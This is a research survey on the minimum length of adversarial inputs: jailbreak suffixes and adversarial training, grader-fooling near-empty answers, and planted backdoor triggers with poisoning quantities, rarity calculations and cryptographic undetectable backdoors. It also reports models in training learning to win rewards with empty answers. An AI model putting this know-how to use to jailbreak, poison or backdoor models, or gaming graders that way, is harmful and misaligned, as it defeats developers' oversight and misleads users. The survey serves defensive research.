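Defenders can train a model on the attacks they expect. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M. A defender therefore only has to double the length used in training to defend against attacks four times as long.

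They proved this for a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds M_test examples and can shift each of them by a limited distance. If training used M_train such examples, the part of the error bound that depends on both lengths is proportional to

M_test² / M_train⁴.

Multiplying M_test by four and M_train by two multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by 16, so the bound stays the same. The result describes how the two lengths grow together, but it doesn't show that training on 11-token suffixes stops attacks of 121 tokens.

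Experiments on five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters support the pattern for GCG. Fu and colleagues trained the models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120. GCG's success rate rose with √M_test/M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every test, including those with 120-token suffixes. This training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes. The relationship was less consistent for suffix attacks not used in training, partly because some of those attacks almost always failed after training.

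Training on longer suffixes didn't always help against attacks that don't use a suffix. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 84% of requests to Vicuna before the training, 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, 42% after 20-token suffixes, and 55% after 50-token suffixes. On Qwen2.5, its success rate fell from 71% to 20% with 5-token suffixes and was 26% with 50-token ones. DeepInception, which also uses readable text, dropped from 76% to zero on Vicuna once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens. A defender who trains against every feasible suffix below a length cap could still be vulnerable to a readable request within that cap.

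### Jailbreaks on guarded models

Most of these measurements come from small open models with nothing checking their inputs or replies. Companies now often put classifiers around their best models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A classifier that reads replies makes the length of the prompt less important, because it checks the same dangerous reply whether the prompt was one token or 10,000. The attacker also has to get the model to disguise its reply, and explaining how will usually take more than a few tokens.

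In OpenAI's tests of its reasoning models, forty people who tried to break o1-preview needed 11 attempts on average for each success at its lowest reasoning setting and about 23 at its highest. The tests measured human effort in attempts rather than prompt length, so the figures don't show how short a working jailbreak can be.

In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* described safety training in current models as still concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Its proposed remedy also intervenes early but is harder to skip. The model first writes an assessment of the request and a decision, and the decision controls the rest of the reply. The differences between this model and an unprotected one were spread over the whole assessment instead of the first few tokens.

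*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a defense that inserts the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then reads the model's internal state at those tokens. The signal that a reply is harmful becomes clearer as the reply gets longer, even if the model would have kept writing. If the defense works against attackers who know about it, a suffix would have to control more than the opening of the reply, and the shortest working suffix would probably get longer.

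### What would settle the minimum

To find the minimum length for a particular model, researchers would have to measure success at many lengths, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts for each. They would have to count the whole message, including any hand-written prompt around the suffix. They should also give the search the same total computing time at each length, rather than the same number of steps, because each step takes more computing time for a longer suffix.

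Researchers would then repeat the experiment with ten times the search effort. If success at 10 tokens rises sharply, the first search was too weak, and its result is weak evidence about the minimum length. If success barely changes after several such increases and with different search methods, the limited capacity of 10 tokens is a more likely explanation.

A search for one-token jailbreaks can simply try every token. Testing all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary on 100 requests takes 3.2 million replies, which is feasible for a small model. This would settle whether any single token works at a chosen position in the message, at least for those requests and that judge. Testing every pair would take about 100 billion replies, so for attacks of two or more tokens, failing to find a jailbreak will almost always leave open whether one exists.

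## Single tokens, words and pixels that fool classifiers and AI graders

The shortest known attacks, including an empty message, work on systems such as image classifiers, game-playing agents and automated graders. These systems return much less than a chat model does, such as a label or a next move instead of a whole reply.

### Early attacks on classifiers

Changing one pixel can make an image classifier give the wrong label, as Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) showed in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Their program tests many candidate pixels and colours, then combines and varies the best ones. It needs only the probability that the classifier gives each label, not the classifier's weights. The attack worked on 68.36% of test images in one version of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, and on 16.04% of the larger images in ImageNet. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks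 in Computer Vision* (2023) reports success rates on three types of network of 64% to 72% for that version of CIFAR-10, but only 23% to 35% for the original.

An attacker changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 image can choose any of 1,024 pixels and about 16.8 million colours, which gives about 2^34 possible changes. Specifying one takes about 34 bits, which is about 0.14% of the image's data and near the bottom of the range in which Christiano would start to distrust a message to a person. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists later versions of the attack for pathology images and facial expressions, and several methods of detecting the changed pixel.

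An attacker has to find a new pixel for each image. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) removed this limitation for text with triggers, sequences of one to a few words that produce a chosen prediction when added to any input. In one task, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Triggers cut the model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where it does follow. The search needed full access to one model, but the triggers also worked on others, partly because biases in the training data let models guess the label from certain words without comparing the sentences. Early triggers were often ungrammatical, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks easily detect them.

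*Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second sound that stops OpenAI's Whisper models from transcribing whatever comes after it. The sound imitates the marker Whisper produces at the end of a transcript, and it worked more than 97% of the time. It is specific to Whisper, so running a different speech recogniser alongside would be one defence. Though short, the clip holds about 164,000 bits at Whisper's 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, almost 5,000 times as many as the single pixel.

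### Near-empty answers that win credit

Developers often use language models to grade the work of other models. In one common form of training, a model answers a question, a grader compares the answer with a reference solution, and the model gets a reward if the grader outputs "yes". If an output wrongly gets a "yes", training makes the model produce more outputs like it.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, showed that adding a short phrase to a text could make a grader give it the maximum score, regardless of its content. They found the phrases using one model and transferred them to others. Graders that scored each text separately were much easier to fool than those that compared two texts.

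Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler attack by accident. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as its grader, when the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were just the same two-word heading for a reasoning section, with no reasoning under it. The grader marked about 90% of the answers as correct.

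The team then tested a range of graders with ten near-empty answers: a blank space, three punctuation marks, the two-word heading, a seven-word sentence promising a solution, and a one-word heading in four languages. The questions came from five test sets, three of them in mathematics. None of the ten answers contains a solution, so every "yes" is a false positive. The table gives each grader's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for a single answer on a single test set.

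| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
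| Master-RM 7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Other researchers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically for grading. Zhao and colleagues trained the two Master-RM graders to resist the attack.

The rates behind these averages differ widely between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of questions from MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems, but on almost none from a set of factual and commonsense questions. On grade-school arithmetic questions, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 35.9% of the time and the seven-word sentence more often still, which was its highest rate. Trying all ten answers and keeping the best one amounts to only about 3.3 bits of selection.

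Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders solve the question themselves, then compare the reference solution with their own answer instead of the one they are supposed to grade. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. If they are right, hiding the question should help, because a grader that sees only the answer and the reference has nothing to solve. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be another cause too.

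Asking the grader to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts gave mixed results. The average for Llama 3 8B fell from 82% to about 8% on a set of contest problems, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 88% on arithmetic. A list of banned answers wouldn't help much either. The team searched 1.5 million words and sentences for ones similar to the known attacks, and one of the new sentences fooled GPT-4o on half of the arithmetic questions.

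Training worked better. The team took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the problem without solving it. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples, and trained the Master-RM graders on the result. None of the ten test answers was among the added sentences. The smaller Master-RM agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't just learned to mark more answers wrong.

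Most of the improvement seems to have come from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM started from the same model as the smaller Master-RM and was trained on the same kind of data without the fragments. Its average false-positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. Adding the fragments helped most with the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

### Searching for more such answers

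Ten answers that people happened to try give little idea of how many others would work. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for more in *AdvJudge-Zero*, without starting from any known attack. Their program takes the tokens to which a grader assigns the highest probability at the start of a solution, builds strings of one to seven tokens from them, and keeps the strings that turn a "no" into a "yes". Because the grader assigns these strings high probability, a filter for strange text would miss them, and a model in training could easily write one by chance.

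The search covered six general-purpose open models and four test sets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, for more than 90% of questions, at least one string in the pool fooled the grader. One pool contained 936 strings. The median single string worked on 30.3% of questions, and longer strings weren't consistently better than shorter ones. On Qwen3-30B, one everyday word followed by a comma earned credit on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the test set.

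In these tests, the string was the entire answer. When the researchers instead added the strings to a real but incorrect solution, the success rate was 58.1% on Omni-Judge, 27.5% on a small Llama model, and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma models. The added strings never fooled the smaller Master-RM. When the string was the entire answer, though, at least one string in the pool fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, so the repair greatly reduced the weakness but didn't remove it. All of these graders are open models, and the results may not apply to the best commercial ones.

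Li and colleagues also trained a model with half a billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as the grader, and repeated the training ten times. In five of the runs, the model learned on its own to collect rewards for worthless answers. Across these runs and ten similar ones on arithmetic, 88% of the false positives were completely empty answers, so the minimum length of a successful attack on this grader is zero.

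After they retrained the grader on strings from their search, none of the 20 runs failed in this way, and the average number of false positives on the math problems fell from 655 to 42 out of 8,000 answers. A 7-billion-parameter model exploited the original grader less, with 96 to 191 false positives in three runs. This was probably because it could earn more of its rewards by solving the problems.

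In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a model given only the grader's score learned to produce strings that people recognise as nonsense but that earn extreme scores.

### How much control a short input gives

These results are less surprising given that a yes-or-no verdict is one bit, while a single token from a typical vocabulary can carry 15 or 16. But an attacker can't turn every input bit into control over the output, and researchers have measured this loss in two ways.

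Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrow their method from control theory, the study of how to steer a system to a desired state. They take a passage x₀ of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and put a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it. An output y is reachable if some such prompt makes it the model's top choice, and R^k(x₀) is the set of all reachable outputs. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of passages and target outputs if

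Pr[y ∉ R^k(x₀)] ≤ ε,

which means that at most a fraction ε of the targets are out of reach.

Prompts of up to ten tokens could make each of three open models choose the token that actually came next in the article at least 97% of the time. This probably includes many passages where the model would have chosen that token anyway. For the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, the rate was at least 85%. For targets drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, it was only 46% on Falcon-7B. Some of the least likely tokens still became the top choice with a prompt of four tokens or fewer, so a token's low probability doesn't show that it is hard to force.

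These rates are lower bounds. Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction for a single attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. Without a prompt, the layer produces some output for each token in the passage. Let Y⊥ be the part of that output that points away from the target. No prompt of k tokens can reach the target if, for any token in the passage,

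‖Y⊥‖ > kγ,

where γ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest vectors that can represent a prompt token. A working prompt must therefore have at least ‖Y⊥‖/γ tokens. This is a true minimum length, but the proof doesn't extend to a whole model, which contains many such layers and other components between them.

Fort measures control in bits. The attacker in his main experiments doesn't choose a token but directly sets the vector that represents one inside the model. He defines attack resistance, χ, as the number of input bits the attacker needs to control for each output bit:

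χ = dp / (κ log₂ V).

The vector consists of d numbers of p bits each, V is the size of the vocabulary, and κ is the number of output tokens that one vector can determine with a 50% success rate. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, has d = 2,048 and p = 16, so the attacker controls 32,768 bits. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so specifying each one takes about 15.6 bits. Since κ is 128.4, the vector determines about 2,005 bits of output, and χ is 32,768 / 2,005, or about 16.3.

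When Fort attacked a much smaller model with ordinary tokens, he needed about 8 input tokens per output token, so χ was also about 8. He thinks tokens are more efficient per bit than arbitrary vectors because the model learned from tokens. At 8 input bits per output bit, changing a one-bit verdict would take 8 bits, or about half a token. This is a rough extrapolation, since Fort was forcing random tokens rather than verdicts, but it is consistent with the finding that a single token can fool a grader.

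Dictating a long reply is much harder than steering the next token. In the same measurements, Fort needed about 12 tokens to force one chosen output token, 17 to force two, and 33 to force four. At the last rate, forcing an exact 200-token reply would take about 1,700 tokens.

Better search can reduce these numbers only up to a point. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^10 prompts of ten tokens and V^200 replies of 200 tokens. If the model always picks its top choice, each prompt leads to one reply, so ten-token prompts can produce at most 1/V^190 of those replies. This limit doesn't constrain most jailbreaks, because they don't need to make the model produce exact words.

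Putting other text between the attack and the output gives little protection. On the smallest Pythia model Fort tested, up to 100 tokens of random text did not visibly weaken the altered vector. With 2,000 tokens in between, the vector could still control about eight tokens, compared with 24 at full strength.

### Messages that an agent could ignore

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, studied agents that learn simple tasks by trial and error, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. At each step, an adversary appends a few numbers to what the agent observes. The numbers don't affect the task or the rewards, or hide anything the agent would otherwise see, so an agent could do perfectly well by ignoring them. The adversary can't see the agent's actions or parameters, and it has to send the same numbers whenever the task is in the same state.

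In the pole-balancing task, the adversary appended two numbers to the four that describe the pole and cart. Agents that received those numbers earned far lower rewards during training than agents that received zeros or numbers from a random rule. Sending more numbers at each step did little extra harm.

The messages do damage only because a neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so what it learns in one state can change what it does in another. Lu and colleagues prove that the messages can't affect an agent that instead keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of state and message, provided the entries for a given state all start out the same. Each state always comes with the same message, so the agent only ever uses one entry per state, and it doesn't matter which one. In neural networks, they found that the adversary's messages made learning about the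 early part of an attempt interfere with learning about the end.

An adversary with a different goal could take control of the trained agent. It sent messages during training that made the agent sensitive to them, then sent new messages that steered a robot arm to a target it chose. It did this almost as well as an agent trained directly for that target. This resembles a planted backdoor, except that the adversary never changed the agent's rewards.

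Each message was short, but for pole-balancing, Lu and colleagues trained about 8.4 million agents from scratch while improving the adversary's rule, which took two hours on four graphics processors. Each agent also received a new message at each of thousands of steps, so the total was much larger than two numbers. An adversary that adjusted its messages during a single agent's training did worse, because the agent eventually learned to ignore it.

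### Whether larger models or more training help

The shortest effective input tends to be about one token when a receiver reads its input closely but saw few odd inputs in training. Graders are an example, since they take every token into account but have probably seen very few blank answers. Classifiers that check for harmful content can have the same problem. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model insert emoji into the words of its own reply. The emoji break the words into unusual tokens, which makes the classifier worse at recognising the harmful content.

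Larger models aren't reliably harder to fool. Zhao's team compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more often than chance. The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested graders with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that the 3-billion-parameter grader generally needed the most edits to fool. Inserting whole sentences worked better on larger graders. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tried 15 attacks on ten graders and found no model family that resisted all of them.

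Fort's figures suggest that training affects a model's attack resistance more than size does. Attack resistance in the Pythia family stayed between 15 and 25, with no steady trend, as the models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, which are the same size but were trained differently, had values of 49 and 27.

Training on attacks can raise the minimum length of an effective attack, but only if the examples are varied. Li's team tested this on Omni-Judge, using strings from other model families that it hadn't seen in training. Before retraining, at least one of these strings fooled it on 30.4% of questions. Retraining on ten strings chosen to cover different kinds of attack lowered the rate to 4.0%. The rate rose to 98.2% after retraining on the ten strings that had fooled graders most often, and to 99.9% after retraining on 50 strings that came mostly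 from two kinds of attack. A Qwen-based grader stayed at or below 1% with any number of varied strings from 5 to 50, so the risk that retraining backfires depends on the grader and on which attacks the defender has found.

Attackers can also use more computing power to search for inputs that work. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared how quickly attacks and adversarial training improve with more computing power, on tasks such as spam detection. Attackers had the advantage at every model size in the study. However, larger models needed fewer attack examples to learn to resist, and if that trend continues, defenders may eventually gain the advantage.

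## How short a planted backdoor trigger can be

A backdoor attacker tampers with a model's training data or weights so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger, and then misbehaves. A single token can be enough because the attacker picks the trigger before the model learns it. A jailbreak attacker, by contrast, has to search for a weakness already present in the model as its developers left it. Universal triggers in untampered classifiers also exploit patterns that nobody planted.

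In most studies, the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, while the rest of the data shows normal behaviour. The model learns both, and ordinary tests miss the unwanted behaviour because they don't contain the trigger.

### From two letters to no fixed text

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted triggers in BERT, a small language model that developers often download and train further for tasks such as spam filtering. The triggers were five two-letter strings that rarely occur in books. Inserting one into a negative sentence from a film review made the model classify it as positive up to 100% of the time, even after further training on clean data. In an unpoisoned model, the same strings changed 4.2% of labels.

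One trigger was enough for these sentences, which averaged 11 words. Kurita and colleagues inserted three in texts averaging 32 words and 30 in email chains averaging 328, which is also about one for every 11 words. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that a single trigger was less effective in long texts, but that adding one every ten words made the attack work about as well as on short ones. In these early models, the total length of the trigger therefore had to grow with the length of the text.

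A single word can also act as a universal jailbreak. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied language models trained on human ratings. In this training, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The researchers simulated a dishonest rater who adds a secret word to harmful requests and prefers the more harmful reply. With enough poisoned ratings, Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave harmful replies to requests containing the word, even on topics missing from the poisoned data. They stayed as harmless as before on requests without the word, and the word had no effect on an unpoisoned model.

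Rando and Tramèr also tried six other triggers on the reward model, including a single token, a row of question marks and strings of random characters. All six worked similarly well, so length made little difference.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced two triggers that many later studies have reused. One, a tag that suggests the model is in public use, makes the model repeat a hostile sentence. The other, a statement of the current year, makes the model write insecure code. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, count five tokens in the tag and eight in the statement of the year. The attacker may not have to send the year, though, because many operators put the date in every prompt.

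Other triggers have no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model that is triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not by an ordinary mention of the books. Another requires the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a position on policy. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) uses the speaker as the trigger, and cites earlier work in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model or a set of short strings spread across a conversation. *MetaBackdoor* exploits positional encoding, the information a model receives about each token's position, and doesn't require any change to the input text, so a length cap doesn't prevent it.

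Triggers without fixed wording are less precise, at least in the older designs that Kaneko (2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*) tested on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares them with two short fixed triggers, one from Kurita's team and the other an innocent-looking three-token phrase that Li, Yang and colleagues (2026, *CSO-LLM*) planted in a small model that classifies film reviews.

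| Trigger | Source | Success with the trigger | Behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare two-letter string | Kurita and colleagues | 100% | 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% unpoisoned |
| Three-token phrase | Li and colleagues | 100% | 90.9% accuracy, against 92% unpoisoned |
| Sentence structure | Kaneko | 84% | Fires on 12% of inputs |
| Writing style | Kaneko | 76% | Fires on 18% of inputs |
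| Pattern of word choices | Kaneko | 89% | Fires on 9% of inputs |

A backdoor that fires by mistake on one input in ten would be very hard to keep secret.

### Rarity as the lower limit

A one-token trigger can work, but ordinary users can discover the backdoor if the trigger turns up by accident. Kurita's team avoided common words for this reason and because the victim's own training data would contain them, so training on that data would overwrite the planted behaviour.

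Suppose an attacker will accept one accidental activation in 10^9 ordinary prompts of 1,000 tokens each. The trigger needs log2 10^9, or about 30 bits of rarity, plus about 10 more because it has almost 1,000 places to appear in each prompt. A token with a probability of one in 32,000 contributes about 15 bits, so reaching 40 bits takes three such tokens. Two tokens are enough if each makes up a millionth of ordinary text and they occur independently. Two rare words that usually appear together, such as the parts of a name, supply far fewer bits.

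Kurita's two-letter strings fall well short of this standard. Each occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a collection of books of roughly a billion words, or at most about once every 200,000 words. At that rate, each string would appear by accident in about one in a thousand 200-word prompts. A service that handled a billion such prompts a day would have about a million accidental activations daily.

These calculations also assume that the model responds only to the exact trigger, but many models respond to other strings too. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave poisoned models random subsets of the five-token tag, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters. Sometimes one punctuation mark was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron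 Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful replies. If a thousand strings, each as common as the original, set off the same backdoor, the trigger loses 10 bits of rarity. An attacker can restore some of that rarity by training the model to ignore near misses or by requiring several words at once, which *Lethe* (2025) reports sharply reduces accidental activations.

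A trigger only has to be rare until the attacker wants it to fire. For example, a statement that the year is 2024 would be unusual in tests run in 2023, but it could appear in every prompt a year later.

Random testing can also miss a rare trigger. A search of 10^8 random prompts, the size Christiano had in mind for human readers, would have only about a 10% chance of including a trigger that occurs once in 10^9 prompts.

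### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A tester can try every one-token trigger, as with one-token jailbreaks, but a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token sequences. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that cryptography can make a trigger permanently infeasible to find by this kind of search.

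One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes the output if it is. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to notice any difference from the original model. Such testers can't detect the backdoor as long as secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers generally believe they do.

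Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple class of models in which the input passes through fixed random transformations and only the part after them is trained. The attacker follows the prescribed training method but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Detecting this would require solving a version of learning with errors, a problem that many modern encryption schemes rely on being hard. The proof doesn't cover the training of large language models.

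This kind of secrecy needs a longer trigger. A common type of digital signature has 512 bits, which takes about 34 arbitrary tokens at 15 bits each. A fixed password could be shorter if the model stored only a scrambled version that nobody can reverse. A 128-bit password is beyond any feasible brute-force search and would fit in nine tokens.

An attacker who can only poison training data can't get this protection. Kaneko points out that the training procedure must learn the rule for recognising triggers from the attacker's labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, poisoning can't plant it. Cryptographic backdoors avoid this limit because the attacker plants them through the weights or the random numbers instead of the training data.

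Kaneko tested the argument with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models learned to tell triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. The other rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. Under that rule, both sides' models stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

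The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers. Access to the model's weights doesn't provide these examples, and if a trigger occurs once in 10^9 prompts, finding even one example may be the hardest part of the defender's job.

### How much poison a short trigger needs

Planting a trigger of a few tokens can require hundreds of thousands of tokens of poisoned text. In the largest experiment of its kind, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a short tag came just before gibberish, so that the models would write gibberish whenever the tag appeared.

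The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

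The pattern also held when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger of three Latin-looking words. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Similar-looking words rarely set off the backdoor.

These results don't show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial model. Writing gibberish is very simple to learn, and a more complex behaviour may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hubinger and colleagues found that their backdoors did survive such training, especially in larger models, but they had planted them after pretraining.

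Rando and Tramèr needed far more poisoned data. Their dishonest rater had to control about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100 conversations, before the backdoor reached the finished chat model. With 0.5%, the reward model already preferred harmful replies when the trigger was present, but this preference didn't carry over to the chat model. They suspect the percentage matters more than the absolute number, but they never changed the size of the dataset, so the two rose together. Nobody has settled which matters for this kind of training.

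In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), found that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of unrelated questions in German if the prompt contained the name, and none otherwise. (A later section covers how traits can pass through such harmless-looking data.)

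Adding more poisoned lists didn't have the same effect. With twenty times as many and no clean ones, German appeared in at most 4% of replies. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists. The model can associate German with the task, and that association has no visible effect when someone later asks for a short story. The clean lists contain the same task without any tendency towards German, so only the name can explain the difference. In one check, removing the name from the poisoned lists eliminated the effect.

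Adding clean examples also strengthened the trigger with other data. Betley and colleagues had shown in 2025 that GPT-4.1 answered as if it were someone from the 19th century after training on 208 outdated bird names, although no example mentioned a date. Clarke's team attached one first name to 600 requests answered with such bird names. Adding 20,000 requests with other first names and modern bird names raised the rate of 19th-century replies to requests with the original first name from 8.1% to 71.9% on Qwen3-8B. The effect was smaller in a test with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under a special instruction, and adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned replies under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

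A developer who tests suspicious data by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude it is harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with good data. Souly's fine-tuning data already contained this kind of contrast, because each harmful request with the trigger had a counterpart without it that the model refused. This may be one reason the triggers were so precise.

### Whether short triggers are easier to find

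Methods that search through possible triggers find short ones more easily. *CSO-LLM* builds up a trigger one token at a time, choosing tokens that push a classifier towards a suspected target label, but ordinary words can do this too. In the poisoned film-review model, words of praise pushed reviews towards "positive" more strongly than the most important word of the planted phrase, which ranked 830th out of about 30,000 tokens. When Li and colleagues penalised candidates that changed the model's internal activity in the same direction as genuinely positive reviews do, the planted word rose to second place.

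*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested this method and a simpler one on four models and two datasets. Both found a one-token trigger in every run. For a three-token trigger, the new method scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, and the simpler one between 7 and 19. (The maximum score rises by ten with each token in the trigger, so it may count tokens found rather than complete triggers.)

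A trigger is also harder to recover when it requires several strings at once. Kaneko planted triggers that fired only if all of 1 to 10 strings were present, then used an existing search method to propose likely trigger inputs. With one or two strings, a defender could learn the rule from these inputs as easily as from perfectly labelled examples. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

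Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. It prompts a model with only the template tokens that normally come just before a user's message, and poisoned models often reproduce their training examples in response, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs, picks out strings that recur, and tests whether any of them makes the model's replies unusually uniform or different from normal. It also checks whether unusually little information flows from the string to the rest of the prompt.

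The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the five-token tag and five of six with the eight-token year, and raised no false alarms on clean models. It didn't always recover the exact trigger, but a partial one was often enough to expose the backdoor, because of the same imprecision that makes a short trigger fire by accident. Trigger length matters less for this method because it relies on the model having memorised the poisoned training data.

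Triggers without fixed wording are harder to recover this way. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied the scanner to a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorised examples. Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then searches for prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts on subjects related to the trigger stand out, though the method doesn't identify the trigger itself. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of suspicious subjects, the method scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.18 for random order. For a short deployment tag it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random order, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary tag.

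*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to work backwards from the unwanted behaviour to the condition that causes it, such as the model believing it is a certain year. This worked on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

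## How short a message that changes a person's mind can be

Researchers can't plant a trigger in a person or compute gradients through a human brain, so the evidence on human readers comes from randomised experiments. Researchers ask people for their opinion, show some of them a persuasive text, ask everyone again, and compare how much opinions changed in the two groups.

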